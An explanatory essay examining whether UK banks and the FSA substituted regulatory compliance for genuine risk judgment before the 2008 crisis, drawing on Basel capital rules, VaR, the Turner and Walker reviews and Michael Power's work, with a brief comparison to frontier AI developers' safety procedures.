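# Compliance and risk judgment in banks before the 2008 crisis, and the comparison with frontier AI developers

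## How bank capital rules and supervision worked before 2008

Most countries require banks to fund a minimum share of their lending with money that can absorb losses, and a public supervisor checks whether they do. In Britain before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, that supervisor was the Financial Services Authority (FSA). The minimum came from the Basel rules, standards that central banks and regulators from many countries negotiate through a committee in Basel. Several large banks failed under this system. Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, took emergency support from the Bank of England in September 2007. The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and HBOS, the group that Halifax and Bank of Scotland had formed in 2001, failed in October 2008, and the government put £45.5bn of equity into RBS alone. Six months earlier, in April 2008, the FSA had still judged that RBS met its legal requirements,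 according to the FSA's report *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011).

A bank can comply with every rule and still be close to failure. Compliance means meeting the regulator's requirements, such as holding enough capital, filing returns and having a risk committee. Risk judgment means assessing whether something on the bank's books could cause it to fail, which requires a view about its particular loans, the people it borrows from, and how both would behave in a bad year.

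The claim examined here is that before 2008 bankers and supervisors substituted compliance for risk judgment. When a bank met a rule or its supervisor was content, they took this as evidence that its risks were under control. This substitution differs from box-ticking, in which people carry out a required procedure for the record, never use it to judge the risk, and may privately think the bank is in trouble. People who make the substitution think the bank is fine. Adair Turner, who became chairman of the FSA in September 2008, came close to admitting that regulators had made this substitution. His foreword to the FSA's report on RBS described an erroneous belief that the newest set of Basel rules "would itself ensure a sound banking system".

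To show that compliance replaced risk judgment, there must be evidence that people stopped looking for risks because a bank had satisfied the rules. Showing that banks met the rules and then failed is not enough, because the rules may have been too lax, or bankers may have known that a position was dangerous and kept it because it was profitable. The same concern applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, if they or their overseers come to treat a completed safety procedure as proof that a model is safe.

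### What capital is for

Suppose a bank has £100m of loans, funded by £95m from depositors and other lenders and £5m from shareholders. The shareholders' £5m is the bank's capital. If borrowers default and the bank loses £3m, the shareholders bear the whole loss. If it loses £6m, its remaining £94m of loans no longer cover the £95m it owes, and it is insolvent.

A bank's failure can harm people other than its shareholders. Banks borrow for short periods and lend for long ones, so almost no bank could repay all its creditors if they demanded their money as soon as they were entitled to it. Doubt about one bank spreads to others, and when banks sell assets at the same time to raise cash, they drive down the prices that all of them depend on. *The Turner Review* (2009), the FSA's inquiry into the crisis, cited International Monetary Fund work which found that recessions linked to banking trouble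 are deeper and longer than others. Shareholders do not bear most of that cost, so they tend to prefer less capital than is good for the public. According to the same inquiry, investors and analysts pressed banks in the years before 2007 to return capital to shareholders because they regarded the existing capital ratios as inefficiently high.

Capital does little to protect a bank against liquidity risk. A solvent bank can still fail if its lenders want their money back sooner than it can sell its loans. Before the crisis there was no international numerical standard for liquidity, so a bank could meet every global capital rule and remain exposed to a run.

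### Risk weights, and how little capital they could require

The Basel Committee agreed its first accord, Basel I, in 1988. Its members wanted the minimum to rise with the riskiness of a bank's assets, so they did not set it as a share of total assets. Instead a bank multiplied each asset by a percentage, its risk weight, and added up the results to get its risk-weighted assets. The rule was then:

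capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

Basel I had only five risk weights, from 0% to 100%. A home mortgage had a weight of 50%, and a loan to any company had a weight of 100%. A bank with £100m of mortgages therefore counted them as £50m and had to hold 8% of that, or £4m, as capital.

The Basel rules also divided capital into grades. Core tier 1 consisted of common shares and retained profits, and tier 1 also included preference shares. Tier 2 consisted of subordinated debt, which a bank repays only after it has paid its other creditors. Tier 1 had to make up at least half of total capital, so its effective minimum was 4%. Basel set no formal minimum for core tier 1, but many regulators, including the UK's, interpreted the Committee's guidelines to mean that it should make up at least half of tier 1, an effective minimum of 2%.

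| £100m of | Risk weight | Risk-weighted assets | Total capital (8%) | Tier 1 (4%) | Core tier 1 (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential mortgages | 50% | £50m | £4m | £2m | £1m |
| Corporate loans | 100% | £100m | £8m | £4m | £2m |

The right-hand column matters most because common equity mainly takes the losses while a bank is still trading. Subordinated debt protects depositors once a bank has failed, because its holders are repaid after them. A lender with only mortgages and the minimum capital could report £4m of capital for every £100m it had lent, yet a 1% loss on those mortgages would wipe out its core capital.

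RBS shows how much the definitions of capital mattered. Basel III, the accord that followed the crisis, counts capital far more strictly and expects a bank like RBS to hold common equity of at least 9.5% of risk-weighted assets in normal conditions. The FSA estimated that RBS had about 2% on that definition at the end of 2007.

Regulators negotiated the 8% minimum rather than calculating how much capital would keep a bank safe. In 2009 the FSA described the Basel I minima as a pragmatic compromise: regulators wanted banks in different countries to compete on equal terms and thought some banks had very little capital, but did not intend to raise requirements across the board. When they drew up Basel II in the following decade, they deliberately set it to keep total capital in the system about the same. Meeting the 8% minimum therefore did not establish that a bank was safe.

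Supervisors could ask banks to hold more capital than the Basel minimum. In the UK, the FSA did this by giving each large bank individual capital guidance, which reflected its view of that bank. But the guidance was not legally binding, and the FSA kept it confidential, so investors could not see when a bank fell below it. When RBS warned the FSA in April 2008 that it might have fallen below its guidance, the FSA still regarded it as meeting its legal requirements because the guidance was not one of them. The FSA had also committed in 2005 to a general policy of not exceeding the European Union's minimum requirements unless it could justify the addition in its own right.

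### The leverage ratio, and the position in the United States

The leverage ratio is a simpler measure that divides capital by total assets, without risk weights. Suppose one bank lends £100m to companies and another lends £200m on mortgages, and each has £8m of capital. Both have risk-weighted assets of £100m, so both report a capital ratio of 8%, but their leverage ratios are 8% and 4%. If each loses 5% of what it has lent, the corporate lender loses £5m and remains solvent, while the mortgage lender loses £10m and becomes insolvent. The risk weights assume that losses on mortgages will be smaller, and a minimum leverage ratio limits the damage if that assumption is wrong.

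Britain had no limit on bank leverage before the crisis, but Canada capped a bank's assets at 20 times its capital, which is a leverage ratio of 5%. US regulators had traditionally applied a leverage ratio to bank holding companies, the parents of commercial banks, but had exempted investment banks. The ratio limited a commercial bank's size relative to its capital even if everything it bought carried a low risk weight. The FSA held that exempting investment banks allowed the very large rise in their leverage between 2003 and 2007, though the exemption alone does not establish that it caused the rise.

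### Value at risk and the trading book

Basel I was designed with loans in mind, which a bank expects to keep until the borrower repays and holds in its banking book. Bonds, derivatives and other positions that the bank intends to trade, or uses to hedge its trades, belong in its trading book. A 1996 amendment to Basel I set separate capital requirements for these positions. The reasoning was that a bank can sell them quickly and pass the risk of later default to the buyer, so it needs only enough capital to survive a few days of falling prices.

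From 1998, banks could apply to use their own value-at-risk (VaR) models to calculate this requirement. In one common version, the bank works out what its current portfolio would have gained or lost on each trading day of the past year. The 99% one-day VaR is the loss that the portfolio would have exceeded on only 1% of those days. The regulator required the bank to hold capital equal to some multiple of the VaR.

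If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is £10m, it should expect to lose more than £10m on 1% of its trading days, or about 2.5 days in a year of 250. The figure doesn't show how much more. A portfolio that loses £11m on its worst days can have the same VaR as one that loses £300m. VaR also depends on which year of past data the bank uses, and a calm year produces a low VaR, which was among the objections the FSA raised after the crisis.

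The standard check on a VaR model is to count exceptions, the days when losses exceed the model's estimate. A 99% VaR model implies two or three exceptions a year, so if there are ten, either the bank has been very unlucky or the model is wrong. RBS's VaR models began to show significant exceptions in August 2007, the month short-term money markets froze. The test works, but late, because a year of calm markets would have produced few exceptions even if the model was bad.

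The resulting capital requirements were very small. The FSA reproduced estimates for four banks in 2007, which the Bank for International Settlements had drawn from their annual reports. Trading assets made up between 27% and 57% of these banks' total assets, and the capital required against market risk was between 0.1% and 1.1% of those trading assets. On these figures, £100m of assets in the trading book required between £0.1m and £1.1m of capital, compared with £4m for the same amount of mortgages in the banking book and £8m for corporate loans. A bank that met certain conditions could choose which book to put an asset in and could move it later, and a good deal of complex and hard-to-sell credit ended up in the trading book.

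### Basel II and the internal-ratings approach

Under Basel I's five risk weights, a mortgage for half the value of a house required as much capital per dollar lent as a mortgage for all of it. Since a lender can charge more for the riskier loan, the rule made risky lending look attractive.

Basel II was meant to fix this by letting large banks work out risk weights from their own records, once their supervisor had approved their models. This was the internal-ratings approach. Banks without approval used a standardised set of weights. Under internal ratings a bank sorts its loans into classes, looks at how each class has performed in the past, and estimates two quantities: the probability that a borrower will default, and the share of the loan that the bank will lose if that happens. Multiplying them gives the expected loss:

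probability of default × loss given default = expected loss

Basel I required the same £4m of capital for £100m of cautious mortgages as for £100m of mortgages to people with almost no deposit, even if the expected losses were very different. If 1% of the cautious mortgages default in a year and, after selling the houses, the bank loses 10% of what those borrowers owed, its expected loss is £0.1m. If 3% of the mortgages with almost no deposit default and the bank loses 30%, its expected loss is £0.9m, nine times as much.

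A bank can cover its expected loss, the defaults of an average year, out of the interest it charges, but it needs capital for years that are much worse than average. Regulators therefore prescribed a method for calculating unexpected loss from the bank's estimates. They set minimum default probabilities, fixed the degree to which loans of one type tend to default together, and required extra capital for long corporate loans. A final scaling factor of 1.06 kept total capital in the banking system broadly at its Basel I level.

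The capital requirement then depends heavily on which years the bank uses for its estimates. Default rates from a boom are low, so a model built on them will produce a low requirement just when the bank is lending most freely. The Committee preferred estimates averaged over a whole economic cycle. According to the FSA, several banks had not developed effective estimates of this kind when Basel II began, because their loss records did not go back far enough or because figures for current conditions were easier to compute.

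Internal ratings also bring compliance and risk judgment closer together than Basel I did. A bank under Basel I could look up the weight for a mortgage in a table without thinking about the borrower, whereas a bank using internal ratings under Basel II has to form a view of the borrower to comply. This was the intention, and on its face it should make banks less likely to substitute compliance for judgment. But a team can still produce a default estimate mainly because the supervisor wants one, in a format the supervisor will approve, while the people who make the loans ignore it.

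### Which rules applied during the boom

Nearly all of the boom took place under Basel I and the 1996 amendment, which limits how far Basel II can be blamed for the crisis. The deadline for implementing Basel II was 31 December 2007, and most UK banks, including RBS, began calculating their capital under it at the start of 2008. By then the Bank of England had been supporting Northern Rock for over three months, and RBS had already bought parts of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, an acquisition that contributed heavily to RBS's failure. Basel II largely kept the VaR-based treatment of the trading book, so that treatment continued in 2008.

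During the boom, banks and supervisors were still preparing for Basel II. The chronology in the FSA's report on RBS lists eight visits to the bank about Basel II between June 2005 and July 2007, and an FSA committee approved RBS's application to use internal ratings in June 2007. If anything replaced risk judgment in those years, it must therefore have been compliance with the old rules, the supervisor's approval, or confidence in new rules that had not yet taken effect. The last is rather odd, since nobody could cite compliance with Basel II as evidence until 2008, but it fits Turner's description of what regulators believed.

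### What the FSA looked at in a firm review

Central staff at the FSA checked the capital and liquidity returns that banks filed, and reported breaches to each bank's supervisory team. This was compliance checking in the narrow sense. The FSA relied on a periodic assessment called ARROW (Advanced Risk Responsive Operating framework) for a view of the bank as a whole. The fullest account of ARROW is in *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which replaced the FSA in 2013.

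FSA supervisors scored risk as impact multiplied by probability. They estimated impact mainly from figures in the firm's returns, since a larger firm could do more harm. For probability, they considered how risky the firm's business was before controls, the quality of those controls, its management, governance and culture, and its available capital and liquidity. They placed each firm in one of four classes, from low to high, which determined how intensively they supervised it, according to Professional Adviser's *FSA explains Arrow risk framework*.

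According to the FSA handbook text preserved in the PRA Rulebook, the purpose of the approach was to focus the regulator's resources, and the risks that counted were risks to its own statutory objectives. The four objectives were market confidence, public awareness, consumer protection and the reduction of financial crime. Financial stability became a separate objective only in 2010. The failure of a large bank would have damaged market confidence, so the score did cover solvency, but it also covered much else, including whether the bank treated its customers fairly.

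The FSA's 2005 review of RBS illustrates the procedure. An internal FSA panel met on 28 January to validate the supervisors' findings. On 17 February the supervisors discussed a draft letter with RBS's chief executive. The final letter went to the board on 4 March with a risk mitigation programme, a list of actions the bank had to take. The supervisors presented their findings to the board on 30 March. Between reviews, supervisors of large banks held a planned series of meetings with senior managers, which the FSA called "close and continuous" supervision. Specialists also sometimes examined a single issue across several firms.

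Full reviews could be up to three years apart. In early 2006 an FSA panel lengthened Northern Rock's interval from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*. The FSA's internal auditors later found that supervisory teams did not have to include "any developed financial analysis" in the papers they gave to the panels, The Independent reported. Northern Rock's problem was its funding. This suggests that a panel could have judged a bank's controls without seeing how its funding compared with that of its competitors.

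Supervisors seem to have looked mostly for evidence that a bank had proper arrangements. The actions they prescribed tended to concern organisation, systems and reporting procedures more than the risks in the business model. When a bank proposed someone for a senior risk post, the FSA checked that the person's past conduct raised no doubts about their honesty, and largely left the bank to judge their technical competence. The City lawyer Richard Burger gave a similar account in *Shooting practice*, an article for compliance officers. He wrote that earlier supervisory visits examined whether systems and controls were adequate, whereas supervisors had since taken an interest in overall strategy.

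The FSA usually assigned the actions in the programme to the bank and asked it to confirm that it had carried them out. How much supervisors checked depended on how much they trusted the bank's management. From 2006 a cooperative firm with good governance could earn lighter supervision, which the FSA called a "regulatory dividend". Supervisors could commission independent reports from outside experts, but they did so only 17 times in 2005/06 and 18 times in 2006/07 across all the firms the FSA regulated.

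Firms took an interest in their risk ratings. *The FSA's Arrow teams are about to swoop*, Anandarajah's article for the insurance trade, reported a 2005 survey by the law firm Beachcroft in which 69% of firms complained that the FSA had not told them how to lower their rating. The FSA responded by adding a feedback session before the letter, the article said. The complaints could mean that firms wanted to know where their real weaknesses lay, or that they wanted a better rating.

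### The three lines model

When the FSA relied on a bank's own controls, it relied on what bankers call the three lines of defence, or the three lines model. HBOS divided its controls this way. For a large loan to a property developer, the first line is the lending team, which makes the loan and is responsible for managing its risk. The second line is the risk and compliance function, which sets limits on such lending, checks the team's loans against them and reports to senior management. The third line is internal audit, which tests whether the lenders and the risk function follow the bank's procedures and reports to the board.

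The division is meant to keep people from checking their own work, but it does not determine what the checkers examine. One risk officer can confirm only that the developer's loan is within the limit and that the file contains a valuation. Another can also ask whether the valuation would hold up in a year when every developer on the bank's books was trying to sell, and whether the limit makes sense if it would not. Both officers have the same job title and position on the organisation chart, and both may report that the loan is within its limit. A supervisor who reviews structures and reporting procedures will have trouble telling them apart.

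## What the Turner and Walker reviews said about rules and judgment

The British government commissioned two reviews that covered how supervisors and boards had handled risk. In October 2008 the Chancellor asked Adair Turner, the new chairman of the FSA, to explain the causes of the crisis and recommend changes to regulation. The FSA published the Turner Review in March 2009. The Prime Minister asked the banker Sir David Walker to examine how boards had run their banks. Walker published a consultation draft in July 2009 and, after more than 180 written submissions, the final text of *A review of corporate governance in UK banks and other financial industry entities* (2009) in November.

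Turner and Walker both thought that rules and procedures had taken up attention that should have gone to risk, but neither review establishes that banks treated compliance as proof that they were safe. Turner focused on global imbalances and the growth of complex credit, and wrote only a few pages about supervision. Walker wrote only a few hedged sentences about boards and compliance.

### Supervisors checked arrangements and left the decisions to banks

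According to Turner, the FSA's approach before the crisis rested on a belief, sometimes implicit and sometimes quite open, that managers and directors were better placed than any regulator to assess the risks in their business. They could be relied on to balance risk and return sensibly, provided that the bank had appropriate systems, procedures and skilled people. On this view, checking the systems was most of a supervisor's job, because good systems should lead to good decisions. FSA reviews therefore seldom challenged a bank's business model. Turner told the House of Commons that the FSA had explicitly said it was not the regulator's function to question a firm's overall strategy, and that this had surprised him when he arrived.

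If supervisors reasoned this way, they took a fact about committees and procedures as evidence about the quality of the lending. But a supervisor could also have followed the same policy without forming any view of the lending, because he thought that was the board's job. Turner's account doesn't show which was more common. It is also a later reconstruction by someone who had not been at the FSA during the boom.

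In evidence to the inquiry behind the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* (2009), Turner described the supervision of HBOS as the competent execution of a mistaken style of regulation. He also quoted a non-executive director of the FSA, who thought that perfect supervision of Northern Rock within the same structure would have made almost no difference to the wider crisis. If they were right, supervisors could have carried out every required procedure well without asking whether the bank's strategy might ruin it, and careless box-ticking was not the main problem. This account was convenient for the FSA because it moved blame from its staff to a philosophy that regulators elsewhere had shared. But Turner conceded that at Northern Rock the FSA had fallen short even by its own standards.

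The Treasury Committee concluded that the FSA's assessment of senior bankers had been "little more than a tick-box formality" unless there was evidence of a shady past. Since December 2001 the FSA had received about 51,700 applications for posts that needed its approval. It had investigated 616 of them in detail because it had adverse information about the candidate. It refused four of those 616, and the applicants withdrew another 75.

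The low refusal rate is weak evidence, because firms rarely put forward candidates they expect the regulator to reject. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, gave stronger evidence when he testified that the industry had been very clear, after a long debate with regulators, that each firm should judge competence for itself. FSA approval of a bank's head of risk was therefore almost no evidence that the person understood risk.

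The committee did not report a case of anyone treating it as such evidence. It did discuss a related worry, which the economist Andrew Lilico called "regulatory badging". If the FSA began to ask harder questions about business models and the competence of senior staff, investors might assume they no longer had to ask such questions themselves. Turner accepted that this could happen in theory but thought it unlikely in practice. Badging is the same substitution, made by investors instead of banks or supervisors. But Lilico was predicting an effect of tougher supervision after 2009, so his argument is little evidence of how investors behaved before 2008.

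### Attention diverted to implementing the rules

Few people can analyse the risks of a large bank, and those same people have to design, apply and check a complicated new rule. Risks that the rule does not cover then get less attention, even if nobody has decided that they matter less.

Turner described the FSA's work on the soundness of banks as "heavily skewed" towards agreeing and then implementing Basel II. This took up a great deal of skilled staff time at the FSA and at all the banks. He thought two risks got too little attention as a result. One was in trading books, where Basel II left the old approach largely unchanged. The other was liquidity, which turned out to be fundamental to the crisis. In a speech launching his review, he said regulators across the world "took their eyes off the ball" on liquidity because they had concentrated on the intricacies of capital rules.

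Some of the testimony to the Treasury Committee supports Turner on what took up time before the crisis. Rod Kent, the former chairman of the failed mortgage lender Bradford & Bingley, said that Basel II had been a large piece of work for his bank and all the others. He also said that the FSA's supervision changed in October 2007, just after the run on Northern Rock. Before then, the bank's usual business with the FSA had been ARROW reviews and Basel II. Afterwards, he said, the bank was often reporting to the FSA daily, mostly about liquidity and funding. His account also suggests that the FSA could find people to look at liquidity once it believed that liquidity was urgent, so a shortage of experts cannot be the whole explanation.

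The same thing seems to have happened among the people who wrote the rules. Turner told the committee that in the 12 years of discussion before Basel II, regulators had argued intensely about how much capital different types of asset should need relative to each other, but had hardly discussed how much capital banks should have in total. He called this "slightly odd, in retrospect". Mervyn King, the Governor of the Bank of England, told the committee that untold expense and manpower had gone into the rules. He thought they made calculations more sophisticated in normal times, when it did not matter much, and that the models were "pretty worthless" when it did.

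The committee adopted this criticism in July 2009. It concluded that the Basel rules did not work in a crisis and had arguably made things worse "by distracting the attention of leading experts". Basel II took effect too late to have set capital too low during the boom, but it could still have distracted experts, because banks and supervisors did most of the preparation in the years before it took effect.

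The weakness of the charge that Basel II distracted the FSA is that nobody measured the distraction. Neither Turner nor the committee gave figures for how many specialists worked on Basel II, or compared the FSA with a regulator that had spent less effort on it. It is also unclear what the specialists would have found if they had been free. Turner attributed the failure to spot emerging problems to a lack of analysis of the financial system as a whole, which an expert on mortgage default models would not necessarily have supplied. He also thought that the FSA had given too much weight to how banks treated their customers, compared with whether the banks were sound, so work on Basel II could have diverted only the attention that remained.

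Walker described a similar pressure on directors. In many banks the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts and internal controls, also oversaw risk. New accounting and legal standards had greatly increased its work, and he feared that it had too little time left for future risks. Partly for this reason, he recommended that large banks set up a separate risk committee. He wanted that committee to concentrate on leverage, liquidity, credit and market risk, and thought that other matters, including information technology and compliance, could divert its attention.

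Simon Ashby, a lecturer in financial services, used the argument against Turner's own proposals. In *The Turner Review on the Global Banking Crisis*, he complained that Turner had given about one page to the governance of firms and had scattered his comments on risk management through the rest. Ashby thought the underlying causes of most crises lie in culture, organisation and the way managers perceive risk. He warned that new rules based on a hasty diagnosis could divert managers and supervisors from those causes and even contribute to the next crisis. He was arguing from studies of earlier disasters and had no new evidence from inside the British banks, but if Basel II could distract people, the rules that followed it could too.

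Diversion can occur without anyone being deceived. A supervisor who spends a year on default models and never gets to liquidity may know that he has not examined it. He makes the substitution only if finishing the work on the models makes him feel he has dealt with the bank's risks. Turner attributed roughly that belief to regulators in his 2011 foreword, but in 2009 he complained mainly about where the effort had gone.

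### A required number in place of the risk

Turner's other criticism comes closer to the substitution of compliance for risk judgment, because it concerns what people believed. Regulators require a bank to calculate a figure, such as VaR or a risk-weighted capital ratio, that is meant to summarise its risk. In time people watch the figure, and when it looks healthy they discount other signs of danger.

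The Turner Review reported that, from about 2003, many commercial and investment banks increased their assets considerably faster than their equity. Measures that adjusted for risk, such as VaR relative to equity, did not show this rise in leverage. The review said this was because the assets were growing mostly in trading books, which needed very little capital, and because VaR models generally showed less risk per pound of trading positions than before.

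The two kinds of measure can diverge. Suppose a bank has £4bn of capital and £100bn of trading assets with a VaR of £500m. Markets then become calmer, with daily price movements half as large, and the bank doubles its assets to £200bn without raising any capital.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trading assets | £100bn | £200bn |
| Capital | £4bn | £4bn |
| Assets ÷ capital | 25 | 50 |
| VaR | £500m | £500m |
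| VaR ÷ capital | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Share of capital lost if assets fall 2% | 50% | 100% |

A director who looks only at VaR will conclude that nothing has changed, although a 2% fall in asset prices would now wipe out the bank's capital. If volatility returns to its earlier level, VaR will double to £1bn, but the bank will already own the assets and may have trouble selling them.

Turner thought directors had been in roughly this position. He wrote that the complexity of the mathematics made it increasingly difficult for boards and top managers to judge the risks. It ended up giving "false assurance" that they could safely ignore other apparent warning signs, such as rapid growth in lending and in the balance sheet. This sentence is the strongest support in either review for the claim that compliance replaced judgment, because it describes people who set aside a plain warning when a calculation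 looked good.

Turner also explained why VaR was most likely to be low when the danger was greatest. A VaR model assumes that a bank is too small to move the market and that other banks act independently of it. In calm markets VaR is low, which encourages many banks to take larger positions. Their trading makes markets more liquid and prices steadier, so VaR falls further. But all of these banks now depend on being able to sell, and if they try to sell together, prices fall much further than the models allow for. Turner wrote that VaR measures showed low risk in the spring of 2007, when risk in the system was in fact very high. He doubted that more data would have solved the problem, because prices during the crisis often moved by amounts that the models treated as almost impossible, even when banks used much longer records.

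This may have been misplaced trust in a model rather than in compliance. VaR was also the industry's own standard technique, so a board that relied on it may have been trusting its own analysts, and might have done the same if no regulator had ever asked for the figure. To blame compliance, one would need evidence that directors trusted VaR more because regulators accepted it, and Turner did not cite any.

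General optimism, rather than reliance on capital rules, could account for a good part of what Turner called false assurance. He told the Treasury Committee that the cost of insuring banks' debt against default was close to its lowest ever in about June 2007. Investors set that cost by trading, not by following a capital rule, and they too underestimated the banks' risk.

The risk-weighted capital ratio is a better test than VaR of whether boards mistook compliance for safety, because banks calculated it primarily to satisfy a rule. A board that took comfort from the ratio while total assets were growing rapidly was making that mistake. Turner showed that risk-weighted measures and plain leverage had diverged, which made the mistake possible, but he did not establish what any particular board had concluded from the ratio.

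### What Walker said about boards

Banks under the same rules had fared very differently, so Walker looked for the explanation in how their boards had run them. He wrote that "some bank boards may have seen risk oversight as a compliance function", meant to meet the capital requirement while leaving the bank as free as possible to borrow.

Walker qualified the remark with "some" and "may", and he did not name a bank or cite a document or an interview to support it. He held many discussions with chairmen, chief executives and other directors during his review, so he may well have heard something of the kind, but he did not say so. In his opening chapter he wrote, slightly more firmly, that there "appears to have been" some tendency for boards to delegate important parts of risk oversight to compliance staff, again with the aim of meeting the capital rules at the lowest cost and with the least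 damage to returns.

Both passages describe boards that wanted to satisfy the rule cheaply. This fits the substitution, since a board that thinks the minimum makes it safe will regard any further capital as waste, but it fits equally well with a board that knows the minimum is dangerous and wants the profits anyway. Walker acknowledged the second possibility just before the passage on delegation, where he wrote that it may have been entirely rational for some boards and shareholders to borrow up to the regulator's limit, because the returns were high enough to justify the risk of failure. He thought this calculation had undoubtedly been an influence in many cases, though he called its extent "moot". He presented the delegation to compliance staff as an additional factor, but did not say what the boards that delegated believed about their risks.

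Walker's remark about "disclosure fatigue" has a similar gap. He thought long reporting requirements had probably left some directors feeling that they could discharge much of their duty on risk by disclosing everything. A director could hold that belief about duty and still worry a great deal about the bank, so it sounds more like box-ticking than like the substitution.

In the preface to his review, Walker warns about box-ticking to explain why he left room for judgment in most of his recommendations. In the July draft he wrote that ticking boxes to conform with specific prescriptions would not assure good governance. In November he went a little further and blamed "overly-specific prescription" for generating such conformity. He does not say in either version that any bank's board had behaved this way before 2008, though readers could easily mistake the warning for a finding about the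 crisis.

The consultation changed Walker's central claim very little. In July he had written that "some boards" may have seen risk oversight as a compliance function, and in November he changed this to "some bank boards". The new wording was narrower, because the review also covered insurers and fund managers. He kept the "may" and added no example, although he had by then received more than 180 submissions. He did broaden another criticism. In July he stated that directors had failed to challenge executives in "some" board situations, but in November he wrote that this challenge "appears to have been missed in many".

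Walker also added a passage on where banks had gone wrong, in answer to some respondents' concern that the draft said so little about audit. His discussions suggested that the critical failures at many banks had "much less" to do with conventional compliance and audit than with poor flows of information, poor analytical tools, and an inability to judge what the information and events in the market meant for the business.

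The passage does not show that compliance replaced judgment. Readers who already believe it did will see support here, because the compliance processes seem to have worked while judgment failed. But the passage would also describe a bank whose directors tried hard to judge its risks and got them wrong. Walker did not address whether directors stopped trying because the compliance reports were clean, which would distinguish the two cases.

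The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales came closer to the point in a submission that Walker printed in his chapter on risk. Commenting on his proposal for separate risk committees, it feared that boards would leave too much of the discussion of risk to them. It wrote that too much reliance on committees could be "as dangerous as too much reliance on risk assessments made by regulators". The institute treated the danger of relying on regulators as something its readers would already accept, which suggests that the idea was familiar in the profession by 2009. It did not claim to have seen a board make that mistake.

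Together, the two reviews suggest how this might have happened. The Turner Review says the FSA relied on boards to make sound decisions. The Walker Review observes that directors were interested in how far they could rely on the regulator to monitor the bank's risks and internal controls. If each side relied on the other, the supervisor could be content because the board was responsible for the bank's risks, and the board because the supervisor had not objected. Each would then have taken the other's lack of alarm as evidence that the risks were under control, and possibly nobody would have examined the loans.

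## The argument that risk management was built to satisfy auditors

Large banks employed people to examine loans and trading positions, and by the early 2000s many also had a chief risk officer and a firm-wide system of limits and reports. Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, thought that such systems could absorb a lot of effort without anyone looking hard at the risks. He traced the problem to auditing, which requires a system that outsiders can check, when they can mostly check only whether a procedure took place.

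### Managing the risk of blame

Power made the first part of this argument to an audience of accountants in June 2004, three years before the crisis, in *The Risk Management of Everything* (Power, 2004). He began with auditors, whose primary risk is that a company's accounts are materially wrong. Their secondary risk is losing money or reputation when this comes out. Power thought that auditors were increasingly preoccupied with protecting themselves, and that other professions, insurers and governments were too.

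A careful audit protects both investors and the auditor. But an auditor can also reduce the risk of blame by turning away a difficult client or adding a disclaimer to the report, neither of which makes the company's accounts more accurate.

Power then explained how this concern had spread to how companies controlled their own risks. Internal controls had once been a private matter. In the early 1990s COSO, a committee sponsored by American accounting and auditing bodies, published a framework for them. By 2004 it was reworking the framework into a template for enterprise risk management (ERM), a firm-wide system for listing, measuring and reporting all risks. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed, required directors to evaluate their controls over financial reporting and auditors to give an opinion on them. In Britain, the FSA supervised a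 firm more lightly if it thought the firm's controls were good. Companies therefore had strong reasons to adopt controls that outsiders could see working.

Visible controls need records, and Power argued that as procedures become more detailed, employees worry more about being seen to break them, which distracts them from the original risk. They also become wary of giving opinions, because a reasonable judgment can look foolish later. He thought the regulations were individually reasonable but together drove opinion "underground", or into coded language with disclaimers. In one of his examples, universities had made student references so bland that employers were hiring consultants to investigate applicants.

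Power did not blame the people who behaved this way. Someone who gives a frank opinion faces the consequences if it turns out to be wrong, while everyone else shares the benefit of frank opinions, so it would not be rational for any firm or profession to change first. He wanted organisations to question their own control systems and stop punishing honest mistakes, and he wanted the public to accept that good judgment sometimes fails.

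The behaviour Power described in 2004 is closer to box-ticking than to the substitution, since employees who keep a file to protect themselves know what the file is for. To explain why bankers thought they were safe, he also had to show how defensive records could reassure people.

### How records become reassuring

Power's *The risk management of nothing* (2009) argued that enterprise risk management (ERM) followed the "logic of the audit trail", and that any security it gave was limited at best and illusory at worst. Power called ERM "fundamentally an accounting-driven blueprint" and said that firms tend to implement it by adding detailed controls and a document trail for each. *The illusion of enterprise risk management*, a review of the essay on the blog Eight to Late, reproduces this passage and several of the other main ones.

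This record-keeping takes up much of employees' time, but Power thought it was also comfortable work. It directs their attention inwards to familiar routines, and he suggested that the records act as a "defence against anxiety" because they let people feel they are following accepted principles. Imagining how a bank might fail is less pleasant and seldom leads to a definite answer.

People might substitute compliance for judgment because completing the procedure relieves their worry. Power offered this explanation as theory, however, and a tired risk officer might complete the same forms and still worry.

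### A limit check and a difficult conversation

Suppose a trading desk owns £5bn of highly rated mortgage securities and pays for them with overnight loans. It earns £40m in an ordinary year. One year in 20, lenders refuse to renew the loans, the desk has to sell in a hurry, and it loses £1bn. Nobody at the bank knows these figures in advance, but a risk officer suspects the overnight funding is dangerous.

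A risk manager with one free afternoon could check that a trading desk's value at risk of £18m is within its £20m limit, then sign a form and file it. Or she could ask the head of the desk what he would do if the overnight loans stopped, and press him to halve the position, which would also halve his profits and losses.

| Over 20 years | Full position | Half position |
|---|---|---|
| Profit in 19 ordinary years | £760m | £380m |
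| Loss in the bad year | £1,000m | £500m |
| Total | −£240m | −£120m |

The conversation could therefore be worth £120m to the bank. But in each of the 19 ordinary years the desk earns £20m less than it would have without it, and the head of the desk knows whom to blame. In the bad year the bank still loses £500m, and nobody sees that it would otherwise have lost £1bn.

The officer has reason to complete the form rather than challenge the desk, even if nobody forbids a challenge. If she completes it and the market then collapses, she can show that the desk was within its limit. If she spends the afternoon arguing instead, internal audit may find that a form is missing, whatever happens in the market. If she argues and fails, she has no evidence that she tried unless someone wrote her questions down, since auditors work by counting signatures in a sample of files.

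If the officer wrote a memo warning of a £1bn loss, her superiors would have to act on it or explain later why they had not. She might therefore soften it until it recommended only continued monitoring, which is the sort of coded opinion Power described in 2004. The bank could also add a line to the form confirming that she had challenged the desk, which an auditor could check, but she could sign it after no more than a friendly chat.

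The officer knows that she has not examined the desk's funding, but her monthly report records only that the desk stayed within its limits. The chief risk officer combines it with reports on 30 other desks, and the directors see a page with no breaches. They may take this compliance as evidence that the risks are under control, because the page doesn't show that the funding went unexamined.

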